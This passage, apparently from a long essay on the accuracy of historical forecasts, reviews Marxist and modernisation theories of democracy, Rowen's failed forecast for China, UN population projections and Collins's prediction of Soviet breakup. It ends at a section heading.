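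People who accept Marx's theory can still disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the rate of profit. Branko Milanovic argues in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* that, on Marxist assumptions, the rate must tend towards zero if AI takes over the entire economy, because no living labour would be left to produce a surplus. But it may rise if automation in one sector is accompanied by growth in labour-intensive work elsewhere. Which of these happens depends on how capable AI becomes and what people want to buy. Marx's theory settles neither, so forecasters who use it must still estimate both, as any other forecaster would.

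### Direction, end state and date

Marx and Engels were right about the direction of much of economic history. They wrote when factory industry was new outside England, and they expected it to spread across the world, tie countries into a single market, favour large firms and turn most people into employees. They also expected repeated crises. Each prediction rested on a cause that they could observe and that continued to operate, such as the advantage of large producers over small ones.

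The end state Marx predicted had no such support. To take over the economy, workers had to become numerous, stay poor, unite and win, and Engels thought they had to do so in several countries at once. Rising wages were enough to stop this sequence. Past revolutions also gave little reason to expect a classless society. Engels observed in 1895 that every revolution so far had replaced one ruling minority with another, but he expected the next to be different because the majority would be acting for itself. Others have inferred a different end state from the same rise of industry, including Francis Fukuyama, who proposed liberal democracy.

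Nobody could work out from Marx's theory when capitalism would end. Marx said which way wages, profits and the size of firms would move, but not how fast, or how far they had to go before capitalism broke down. Engels based his dates on the timing of past crises and, later, on election results, and he could have made the same calculations without historical materialism.

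## Modernisation theory and the spread of democracy

After the Second World War, a group of mostly American social scientists agreed with Marx that industry transforms politics, but expected it to lead to liberal democracy. Their view, modernisation theory, is easier to test than Marx's because researchers can compare the dozens of countries that have industrialised since then.

### Rostow's stages and Lipset's correlation

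Walt Rostow, an economic historian who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set out the best-known version of the sequence in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled "A Non-Communist Manifesto". In place of Marx's stages he proposed five others: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity and the age of high mass consumption. Take-off is a period of two or three decades in which growth becomes self-sustaining. Before it, some shock, often contact with a more advanced foreign power, persuades a new elite that modernising is worthwhile. During take-off, investment rises from about 5% of national income to more than 10%, a few industries such as cotton or railways grow fast and stimulate growth in others, and institutions change to sustain that growth. Rostow thought a country reached maturity about sixty years after take-off began.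 Marx had expected communism to follow capitalism, but Rostow regarded it as a disease of the transition.

Rostow dated Argentina's take-off to 1935 and India's and China's to about 1952. Argentina then fell further behind the rich countries, and sustained rapid growth began in China only after 1978 and in India around 1980. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, objected that investment had usually risen much more gradually than Rostow's theory required. The stages fit Britain's history fairly well but did little to predict which poor country would grow next.

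The claim about democracy came from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. His *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) compared stable democracies with other regimes in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America. In Europe and the English-speaking countries, the stable democracies averaged $695 in income per head, against $308 for the rest. They also had more industry, bigger towns and better schools, and Lipset thought these factors were so closely related that they formed a single factor.

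Lipset proposed several causal steps between economic development and democracy. Education makes people more tolerant of their opponents and less receptive to extremists. Rising incomes enlarge the middle class and give workers less reason to want a revolution. The economist Robert Barro notes that Lipset also stressed private organisations, which check the power of the state. Lipset warned that none of this justified the hope that more wealth and education would necessarily spread democracy, but many people who used his correlation forgot the warning.

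### Creating democracies and keeping them

A correlation between wealth and democracy can arise in two ways. Dictatorships may become democracies as they get richer, or democracies may appear at any income but survive only in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) tested these explanations separately in *Modernization*. They called the first "endogenous" democratisation, because development produces democracy, and the second "exogenous".

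They classified the regimes of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that depended mainly on oil. To count as a democracy, a country had to fill its executive and legislature through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. This gave 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships. They counted how often each kind of regime was replaced by the other at each level of income, measured in 1985 dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries.

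| Income per head | Chance per year that a dictatorship becomes a democracy | Chance per year that a democracy becomes a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The figures in the right-hand column fall with each row. A democracy in the poorest group had an expected lifespan of eight years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, at $6,055. The thirty-two democracies above that income had lasted a combined 736 years.

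This difference in survival alone would produce Lipset's correlation. If dictatorships become democracies at a yearly rate a, and democracies become dictatorships at a yearly rate b, the share of democracies approaches a/(a + b) in the long run. Suppose a is 2% at every income, so that wealth does not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. With the table's figures for b, democracies would still make up about 14% of the poorest countries and 69% of those with incomes between $5,001 and $6,000.

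Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there are "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies". Only nineteen dictatorships had developed over a long period and reached $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely as not to be a democracy. Some fell at about that income, but Spain and Taiwan stayed dictatorships for years afterwards, and Singapore was still one in 1990, at $11,698. Even when a transition followed growth, the timing might have been a coincidence. Taiwan grew rapidly from 1961 and held its first contested presidential election around 1995, but a dictatorship with a constant 2% annual risk of falling would have had an even chance of doing so over that period without any growth.

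Their conclusion is stronger than their table supports. A dictatorship with an income between $5,001 and $6,000 was about nine times as likely to fall in a given year as one below $1,000. But dictatorships at every income level were unlikely to fall in any particular year, so even if wealth does help to create democracies, a forecaster cannot tell from a country's wealth when to expect one.

### Boix and Stokes's reply

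Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, argued that wealth's apparently weak effect on democratization came largely from the choice of countries and years. The fall in the middle column above $7,000 rests on one transition in thirty years of observations. There were few rich dictatorships to observe, as one would expect if development had already turned most dictatorships into democracies before they became rich. The sample also began in 1950, when seventeen of the twenty countries that entered it with more than $4,000 per head were already democratic, so it leaves out how they became democratic.

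Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. They estimated that before 1925, a dictatorship's annual chance of becoming a democracy rose from under 5% at a per capita income of $1,000 to over 20% at $3,500. The effect of income was small after 1945, but it became large again when they excluded oil producers and Soviet-controlled countries, some of which might have democratised sooner without that control.

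Boix and Stokes also disputed Przeworski and Limongi's suggestion that people in rich countries gain less by fighting for a dictatorship, because extra income matters less to those who already have plenty. They pointed out that the same reasoning should make a dictator's supporters in a rich country readier to accept elections. They thought the underlying cause was income equality. Where incomes are more equal, voters will take less from the rich, so the rich have less to fear from giving everyone a vote.

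Their reply defends the claim that development can create democracies, but it makes forecasting harder. Before 1950, countries had an even chance of being democratic at an income of about $2,500, while afterwards they needed about $4,000. If the threshold depends on equality, foreign powers and the period, a forecaster who knows only a country's future income can't tell whether the country will have reached it.

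### What a fixed effect removes

Most of this evidence compares different countries, but a forecast is about what will happen within one country. Suppose country A has an income of $20,000 and a democracy score of 0.9, while country B has an income of $5,000 and a score of 0.3. Both then double their incomes, and neither score changes. The richer country is more democratic in every year, but growth has not made either country more democratic.

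Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Income and Democracy*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, made the comparison within countries. Leaving out some control variables, their equation is

d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + γ·y(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t).

Here d is the democracy score of country i in period t, y is the logarithm of its income per head, and u is the unexplained remainder. The term μ(t) absorbs changes that affect the whole world. The fixed effect δ(i) is a constant for each country that absorbs its unchanging traits, such as its geography, its colonial past or a long-settled religion. The United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia, perhaps for reasons centuries old. With the fixed effects included, that difference no longer counts as evidence, and γ measures whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it becomes richer.

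Without fixed effects, γ was 0.072 for 1960 to 2000. Adding them reduced it to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. The old figure is within two standard errors of the new one, so this estimate does not quite rule it out. But other methods gave estimates below zero, including two that used past savings rates and trading partners' incomes to isolate changes in income that democracy was unlikely to have caused. A follow-up, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, also found no effect of income on the survival of democracies, so even Przeworski and Limongi's more secure result is in dispute.

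Fixed effects cannot detect an influence that takes longer to act than the period the data cover. Acemoglu and colleagues found no link between income and democracy within countries over the twentieth century, but they did find one over five hundred years. They suggest that societies took different paths at a few critical moments, such as colonisation, and that some paths led to both wealth and democracy. Among former colonies, the five-hundred-year link disappeared once they accounted for population density in 1500, the date of independence and how constrained the country's early rulers were. In a later article, *Democracy, Development and the International System*, Boix maintains that income does cause democracy, but that the effect weakened after the war. Both sides find that income had little effect, on average, in the most recent decades, though they disagree about history as a whole.

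### Inglehart and Welzel's revision

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, political scientists who worked with the World Values Survey, tried to repair the theory by arguing that wealth leads to democracy by changing people's values. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argued that industrialisation makes people more secular and more trusting of bureaucratic authority, which suits a dictatorship as well as a democracy. They argued that after the later move to services and knowledge work, people who grow up secure and use their own judgement at work come to value self-expression and eventually demand political freedom. They treated these changes as tendencies that a country's religion and history could slow or divert.

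This explains why the Soviet Union could industrialise without democratising. It also gives forecasters something to measure besides income. But people may come to value self-expression because they already live in a democracy. When Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen re-examined the survey data in 2017, they found no clear evidence that such values make democratisation more likely. Inglehart and Welzel also forecast in their book that China would become a liberal democracy within about two decades, but it had not done so by 2025.

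### Fukuyama's end of history

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, published his essay "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He expanded it into the book *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He followed the German philosopher Hegel in using "history" to mean the development of ideas about how to organise society. He argued that this development had arrived at liberal democracy and that there was no better system left to discover. He did not say that wars and coups would stop, or that every country would soon be a democracy.

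Fukuyama's book gives two causes for the spread of democracy. The first is modern science, whose military and economic advantages push every society towards industry and markets. He thought this could produce a rich dictatorship as easily as a rich democracy, so he added a second cause, the desire to be recognised as equals, which only democracy satisfies. He was therefore less confident than many modernisation theorists that growth alone leads to democracy.

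In a 2014 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, Fukuyama conceded that democracies can decay and that effective states are harder to build than he had assumed. He called China's system the most serious rival to liberal democracy, but he still thought that in fifty years China was more likely to resemble the West politically than the West was to resemble China. In 2022 he argued in *The Atlantic* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's prolonged Covid lockdowns showed what goes wrong when one man makes the decisions.

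Since the thesis is about ideas, only a rival system that people came to regard as better could refute it, not any number of coups. Fukuyama never said how we would recognise such a system. People can at least check the comparison he offered in 2014 when 2064 comes.

The figures rule out a steady advance of democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, and that 74% of people lived in autocracies. V-Dem's average rating across countries was back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average was back at its 1978 level, mainly because large countries such as India have become less democratic. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy*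 (2026) reports a twentieth consecutive year of decline in global freedom.

Some of the decline is in rich countries. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that America's score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in a year, taking it from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Przeworski and Limongi asked only whether a country holds elections that the opposition can win, and V-Dem found that American elections remained largely unaffected, so this does not yet contradict them. It does show that wealth offers less protection to courts, legislatures and the press than to elections.

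### Rowen's forecast for China

The most specific forecast from modernisation theory came from Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford. In his 1996 article "The Short March", he predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. He proposed a more modest test, expecting Freedom House to rate China at least Partly Free by then. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates every country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

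Rowen's reasoning, as he recalled in *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), started from the observation that every country with an income per head of at least $8,000, in 1995 dollars adjusted for price differences, was at least Partly Free, except those that lived on oil exports. He also thought China was on course to reach that income. An article for the Hoover Institution put China's growth per head over the previous twenty years at 6% a year and projected an income of about $7,000 per head by 2015 if all went well. In another Hoover Institution piece, Rowen compared China with Taiwan, which had been at China's income level in the early 1970s and had since held a free presidential election. He thought China's freedom score in 2015 would be about the same as Taiwan's 33 out of 100 in 1984.

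Rowen revised the forecast twice. In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), he reported that he had overestimated China's 1990 income as $1,950 instead of $1,750. Assuming cautious growth of 4.5% a year, income would reach about $6,500 by 2020, or $7,500 in 1998 dollars, so he moved the date to 2020. By 2007 growth had been much faster, and he moved it to an earlier date. The abridged text in *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010) gives the new income path.

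| Year of forecast | Income per head expected | Rating expected | Rating given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | About $7,000 by 2015 | Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free |
| 2001 | $7,500 by 2020 | At least Partly Free by 2020 | Not Free |
| 2007 | $10,000 by 2015, about $14,000 by 2025 | Partly Free by 2015, Free by 2025 | Not Free in both years |

The dollars in the table come from different years, but China met or beat every income forecast. The World Bank estimates that its income per head was about $13,000 in 2015, or more than $8,000 in 1995 dollars. Rowen also expected the average adult over 25 to have almost eight years of schooling by 2025, which was about right. But China's freedom score in 2015 was 7, the same as in 1998. In 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms, and V-Dem now places it among the least democratic countries in the world.

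Rowen's 2007 forecast was conditional on continued growth in China's income and education. Both kept growing, so his defenders cannot blame a slump or a war. The forecast failed because the link between income and freedom did not hold.

One problem was that Rowen used evidence about how democracies survive to support a claim about how they arise. In 2001 he cited work by Przeworski and others showing that democracy becomes very stable above a certain income. This is a good reason to expect a democratic China to stay democratic once it is rich, but it doesn't explain how China would become a democracy. Rowen did have other evidence, since Spain, Portugal, Chile, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea had all become democracies at roughly the income he had in mind.

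Those six countries were a poor reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. None had a ruling communist party, and most depended on democratic allies or wanted to join a democratic Europe. Rowen could point out that all thirty-one countries above $7,500 in 1998 were at least Partly Free, but many had been democracies for decades, so they were not evidence of what happens when a one-party state grows rich. The correlation between income and democracy also varies with the countries one chooses. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income predicted democracy much less well there than in the world as a whole.

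Przeworski and Limongi's table gives a rough idea of how confident Rowen could have been. Suppose China had $2,000 per head in 1996, in the table's dollars, and grew by 7% a year. It would have reached about $7,200 by 2015, after about six years in the $2,001–3,000 band, four in the next, three in each of the two after that, two between $6,001 and $7,000 and one above. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives

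0.972⁶ × 0.984⁴ × 0.951³ × 0.936³ × 0.938² × 0.967 ≈ 0.47.

The chance of a transition by 2015 was therefore about 53%. If dictatorships fall at a steady 2% a year whatever their income, it was about 32%. Rowen forecast only a rating of Partly Free, which is easier to reach than democracy, so his forecast was somewhat more likely to come true. The rates also rest on few cases, none of which closely resembled China. But even someone who took the correlation seriously had reason to treat the outcome as uncertain.

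Some of Rowen's contemporaries expected the opposite. Herscovitch (2013), in *Accountable Authoritarianism*, argued that China would remain undemocratic despite its growing wealth, and Chin (2017), in *The Longest March*, replicated Rowen's model and argued that democratisation was not imminent. China's leaders also knew the theory. In 2013 the Communist Party warned officials against constitutional democracy, an independent press and civil society in an internal directive known as Document No. 9. Growth was supposed to bring freedom through much the same channels. Like Bismarck's social insurance, the directive was a precaution against the change that others had forecast.

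Rowen cited Barro's finding that political institutions lag behind economic and social conditions by about two decades to explain why China was less free than its income predicted. The lag also offers one defence of his theory. If it runs from about 2015, when China passed Rowen's original benchmark, the country's freedom should catch up by about 2035. Anyone who uses this defence should say now what a Not Free rating in 2035 would mean for the theory.

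## Population forecasts from Malthus to the United Nations

Rowen was right about China's income but wrong about its politics, and population forecasts have a similarly mixed record. The writers who predicted mass starvation were badly wrong, but in 1963 demographers at the United Nations (UN) projected the world's population in 2000 with an error of about 1%.

### Malthus's mechanism

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, as the settler population of North America had, while farmers can at best increase food production by the same amount every twenty-five years. If both quantities start at 1, after 225 years population would be 512 and food 10. Since population cannot outgrow food by that much, Malthus concluded that it must be held back by famine,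 disease and war, which raise deaths, and by late marriage, which reduces births.

In Malthus's theory, when wages rise, people marry earlier and fewer of their children die. More workers then share the produce of the same land, and wages fall until the population stops growing. A better plough therefore eventually leads to more people, who are as poor as before. Malthus thought this had always been happening, so he was claiming to have found a law, not only warning of a future disaster. His theory describes pre-industrial England fairly well. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who reconstructed the country's population from parish registers, found that marriages rose and fell with real wages after a delay.

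The law stopped describing England soon after Malthus published it. The population of England and Wales rose from 8.9 million in 1801 to 32.5 million in 1901, and by then real wages were far higher. New techniques and imported grain made the supply of food and other goods grow faster than the population. From the 1870s, couples also had fewer children as they became richer, the opposite of what Malthus expected. He had some evidence for his rate of population growth, but his limit on food was a guess about what farmers would learn to do.

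### Ehrlich's famines and his bet with Simon

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions at most in that decade, and the world's death rate fell. India had over 150 million more people by 1980 and no famine on the scale he expected. Its wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, as farmers planted high-yield varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

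The argument from reflexivity, that warnings like Ehrlich's prompted the effort that prevented the famines, is a weak defence of his forecast. India had imported large quantities of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book appeared. Ehrlich had also ruled out this defence by saying that no programme would help.

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages of raw materials were usually temporary, because high prices lead people to find more of a material, use less of it or replace it. In 1980 he offered Ehrlich a bet on raw material prices, and let him choose the materials and any end date more than a year away. Ehrlich and his colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would.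 The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet is weak evidence for Simon's theory. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Simon would have won only 38% of the time in other periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider also offered him a second bet, on fifteen trends that included a warmer climate and less cropland per person. Simon declined, comparing it to betting on the state of the running track when he wanted to bet on the athletes. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen. Ehrlich, then, was fairly good at predicting physical trends but much worse at predicting how they would affect people, who respond to shortages.

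### The demographic transition

Demographers had a better account than Malthus of what happens to population as countries develop. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes the demographic transition as "the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families". In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Birth and death rates are both high, and the population grows slowly if at all.
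2. Better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths, especially among children. Births stay high, so the population grows fast.
3. Births fall. Parents no longer need as many births to have the same number of surviving children, schooling makes each child more expensive, women have more education and paid work, and contraception becomes easier to get.
4. Birth and death rates are both low, and growth slows, stops or reverses.

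In the early 1960s, countries fell into two clear groups by birth rate. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects as Assessed in 1963* (1966), about two-thirds of developing countries had between 39 and 50 births a year per thousand people, while about two-thirds of developed countries had between 17 and 23. Death rates differed less, because they had already fallen in much of the developing world. With 45 births and 15 deaths a year per thousand people, a country's population grows by 3% a year and doubles in about twenty-three years.

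The theory gives the order of events and some reasons for it, but no dates. In 1963 the UN doubted that births in some large, fast-growing areas would start to fall before the end of the century. The theory also doesn't specify where the birth rate will settle. Many demographers assumed it would be near 2.1 children per woman, the level at which each generation replaces itself when few children die.

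### How the UN projects a population

The simplest way to forecast population is to extend the curve of the total, as Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues did in 1960 when they calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. The UN uses the cohort-component method instead, which keeps track of people by age. It starts from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

population in five years = population now + births − deaths + net migration.

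*The Accuracy of the United Nation's World Population Projections* (Nico Keilman, 1997) describes how demographers project a population. They start with the number of people of each sex in each five-year age group, apply a death rate to each group, and move the survivors up to the next one. Then they multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age to get the youngest group, and add or subtract migrants. The result is the starting point for the next five years.

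A simplified country with three age groups, projected in thirty-year steps, shows why this works. Suppose that in each step 95% of people under 30 survive, 80% of those aged 30 to 59 survive, and everyone aged 60 or over dies. Half of each group are women, and nobody migrates. Women who are under 30 at the start of a step have all their children during that step. The table gives the population in millions if these women have an average of 1.5 children, and if they have an average of 2.1.

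| Age | Now | After 30 years, 1.5 children | After 30 years, 2.1 children | After 60 years, 1.5 children | After 60 years, 2.1 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40 | 30 | 42 | 22.5 | 44.1 |
| 30–59 | 30 | 38 | 38 | 28.5 | 39.9 |
| 60–89 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Total | 90 | 92 | 104 | 81.4 | 114.4 |

The second fertility figure is 40% higher than the first, but after thirty years the total population is only 13% higher. The number of people over 30 by then is the same in both cases, because they are all alive today. After sixty years the total is 41% higher, because the extra children have had children of their own.

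### What the UN expected for 2000

The UN made its first world projections in 1951. Its 1963 assessment also lists the earlier results, which the table gives in millions. The 1980 outcome comes from Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), and the 2000 outcome is the estimate in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American review of population forecasting.

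| Year of projection | 1980: low, medium, high | 2000: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | High variant only: 3,636 | None |
| 1954 | High variant only: 3,990 | None |
| 1957 | 3,850, 4,220, 4,280 | 4,880, 6,280, 6,900 |
| 1963 | 4,147, 4,330, 4,551 | 5,449, 6,130, 6,994 |
| Outcome | 4,440 | 6,060 |

The 1957 medium projection for 2000 was 3.6% too high, and the 1963 medium projection was about 1% too high. But even the high variant of the 1951 projection for 1980 was 18% too low. The demographers had assumed that birth and death rates would stay at their 1946–48 levels, and they had underestimated China's population by about 100 million, as its 1953 census showed.

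The world's population in 1980 was above even the high variant of the 1957 projection, but by 2000 it was below the medium variant. According to Keilman's figures, the projected death rate for the late 1960s was 7.6 per thousand too high and the projected birth rate 3.2 too high, so the projected population grew too slowly. For the late 1980s, the projected death rate was too high by about the same amount, but the projected birth rate was 10.1 too high, so the projected population grew too fast. The two errors in growth happened to cancel out around the end of the century.

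Errors in different regions also cancelled out. Between 1957 and 1963, the UN raised its medium projection for Africa in 2000 by 48% and cut the one for East Asia by 31%, but the world total changed by only 2%. Later projections were not always more accurate. The 1968 projection of world population in 2000 was 7% too high, the largest error among those the National Research Council examined. On average, the UN's world projections for 2000 made from 1958 onwards were off by 2.8%.

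### Errors by country, age and horizon

The National Research Council found much larger errors for single countries. Projections were off by an average of 4.8% at five years and 17% at thirty years, and some errors exceeded 50%. Over twenty years, the average error was 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with at least 100 million.

Part of the reason is migration, which adds up to zero for the world but not for a country. Forecasters predicted even its direction correctly only 60% of the time. In the Middle East and North Africa, where workers moved suddenly to the oil states, 25-year projections were wrong by almost 25% on average. Another part is bad starting data. Keilman mentions Nigeria's 1991 census, which counted 88 million people when officials had expected 123 million.

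The errors by age follow the pattern in the worked example. Projections for large regions were usually within 2% for people aged about 15 to 64. But fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America were 12% too high for children under five, because women had fewer children than expected, and 12% too low for people over eighty, because old people lived longer than expected.

Demographers' forecasts improved in the 1950s and 1960s. Since the 1970s, most of the apparent improvement has come from later forecasts for 2000 having fewer years to cover. Keilman found that in three rounds of UN projections, the new birth rate forecasts for North America were less accurate than the ones they replaced.

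### South Korea's fertility

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. South Korea's rate had fallen to 1.18 when its statistical office made its 2016 projection, which showed a recovery the next year. The office's 2019 projection showed a low of 0.86 in 2021 and then a rise. The Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"* reports that all of the office's projections had included a rebound, but the actual rate kept falling short. The rate was 0.78 in 2022.

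Kim and Staetsky (2017), in *A Targeted Approach to Increasing Fertility*, were even more optimistic. They argued that Korean women were postponing children, as many European women had done, rather than giving them up. They fitted curves to the birth rates of women in different age groups since 1993, extended them, and forecast a fertility rate of about 1.7 children per woman by 2024. The curves fitted the past very well, but the rate in 2024 was about 0.75.

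The same paper contains a much safer forecast. In 2015, South Korea had 1,836,890 women aged 30 to 34 but only 1,111,014 girls aged 0 to 4, who will be 30 to 34 in 2045. Leaving out deaths and migration, the country will then have 40% fewer women at the age when Korean women have most of their children. Those women would need a birth rate 65% higher to have as many babies. Similarly, the statistical office's 2015-based projections put the share of people over 65 in 2022 at 17.1 or 17.2%, depending on the variant. The actual share was 17.4%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. That was just outside the office's narrow range, but a far smaller miss than the one on fertility.

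In November 2024, the U.S. Census Bureau dropped its assumption that fertility would gradually recover. *Census Bureau Releases Updated Population Estimates and Projections for 34 Countries* (2024) explains that the assumption rested on theory and lacked evidence. Korean births had been rising since July of that year. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that they have now risen for twenty-seven months in a row, and that the fertility rate reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. The causes include more marriages and a larger number of people in their thirties. The rate is still less than half of replacement, and nobody knows whether the rise will last. The UN projections in Global Issues' *The Country with the Lowest Fertility?* (2025) for South Korea's population in 2100 range from 14 million to 32 million, compared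 with about 52 million today.

Fertility is also the main source of disagreement about the world total. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. The United Nations (2024) now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In an August 2026 paper, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author project a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056, according to *新研究* (2026) from the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻). They found that fertility was still on a downward trend in 219 countries and territories and had clearly stabilised in none.

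### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, extended this kind of bookkeeping to the whole world economy. It used a computer model, World3, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model's "standard run", industry uses up the cheap resources, has to spend more and more capital on extracting the rest, and starts to shrink early in the twenty-first century. Food production then falls, followed by population. If resources are twice as plentiful, pollution causes the collapse instead. In other runs, people avoid collapse by limiting births and industrial growth in time. The runs were conditional forecasts, but many readers took the standard run as a prediction.

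Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, reported in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in a 2020 paper. She found that the data most closely matched two other runs, one that assumes twice the resources and one that assumes rapid technological progress. The second shows a decline but no collapse.

These runs look much alike until about 2020. A good match up to then supports the claim that population, industry and pollution would grow, which almost any forecaster would have made, but it is weak evidence about a collapse. Nobody can directly measure how much of the world's non-renewable resources remains, so Turner and Herrington also had to choose substitutes for that figure. Economists have objected since the 1970s that the model has no prices, and so leaves out the response to scarcity that Simon relied on.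 The next two decades should be a better test, because the runs diverge then.

### Why the good forecasts were good

Population is a large stock that changes slowly. The National Research Council expected about half of the people alive in the late 1990s to still be alive in 2050. The UN was therefore mostly counting people who already existed. Ehrlich was forecasting harvests, which can change faster because farmers start again every year and can change what they plant.

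The identity also helped because it lets demographers work out how many seventy-year-olds there will be in 2050 without a theory of why people have children. When a projection fails, they can trace the error to births, deaths, migration or the starting count, as Keilman did, and correct that part. But the identity does not supply the birth rate, so demographers had to rely on trends and theories for that, much as Rowen did.

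The UN also published ranges. In 1963 it called the range between its low and high variants a "zone of greatest plausibility" and warned that the outcome could fall outside it. The UN made no allowance for major wars or for medical discoveries that would greatly lengthen life. The range for 2000 was about 1.5 billion people wide, a quarter of the medium projection, so including the actual population showed little forecasting skill. The range also equaled the sum of the regional ranges, although the UN thought it unlikely that every region would be near the same extreme at once.

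Because the UN attached no probability to that range, nobody can say whether it was well calibrated. In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, the statistician Michael Stoto proposed measuring how far earlier projections had missed and using those errors to set confidence intervals for new ones. This method still assumes that future surprises will be about as large as past ones, and the people who made the early projections had never seen a fertility rate below 1.

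## Forecasts of state breakdown: the Soviet Union and the United States

Forecasts of state breakdown depend much more on theory than population forecasts do, because nobody can count future revolutions the way demographers count people. Two forecasters who started from theories of why states fail later claimed success. In 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins argued that the Soviet Union would fall apart. In 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to history, forecast a decade of growing instability in the United States.

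### Collins's geopolitical theory

Collins measured a state's power by the territory it can control militarily. Krzysztof Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, lists the five principles of the theory, which Collins first published in 1978:

1. Larger and richer states expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones.
2. States with enemies on few sides, which Collins called marchlands, have an advantage over states with enemies on many sides.
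3. States in the middle of a region, fighting on several fronts, tend to break up.
4. Marchland states eventually absorb the states in the middle or turn them into buffers.
5. An empire disintegrates when controlling its territory costs more than its resources can cover.

Collins (2002) adds in *Geopolitics in an Era of Internationalism* that empires grow over centuries but tend to collapse within a few years. When they overextend, they lose wars and empty their treasuries, their rulers lose legitimacy, and their elites quarrel over who should pay.

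Russia was once a marchland. Moscow lay near the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement and had fewer neighbours than the principalities that bordered Lithuania and Poland. It united the Russian lands between about 1390 and 1520 and later expanded across Siberia. But by the 1970s the Soviet Union had rivals on nearly every side. It and its allies had 478 million people, against 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. NATO alone produced almost four times as much as the Soviet bloc.

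Collins concluded that Russia would eventually break up into smaller states. A military defeat or political crisis would have to start the process, which would then speed up. He expected the Soviet Union to split along the borders of its republics because they nominally had their own governments and kept national identities alive. It split along those borders in 1991. Collins's forecast was structural, meaning that he derived it from a stated mechanism and measured conditions rather than from a past pattern alone.

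He presented it in lectures at Yale and elsewhere in 1980, to a cool reception. Liberals told him he sounded like an American chief of staff, and Russian dissidents did not want to hear that their enemy was weak. He did not publish it until 1986. According to *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, most analysts thought the Soviet system would probably endure.

### How much Collins got right

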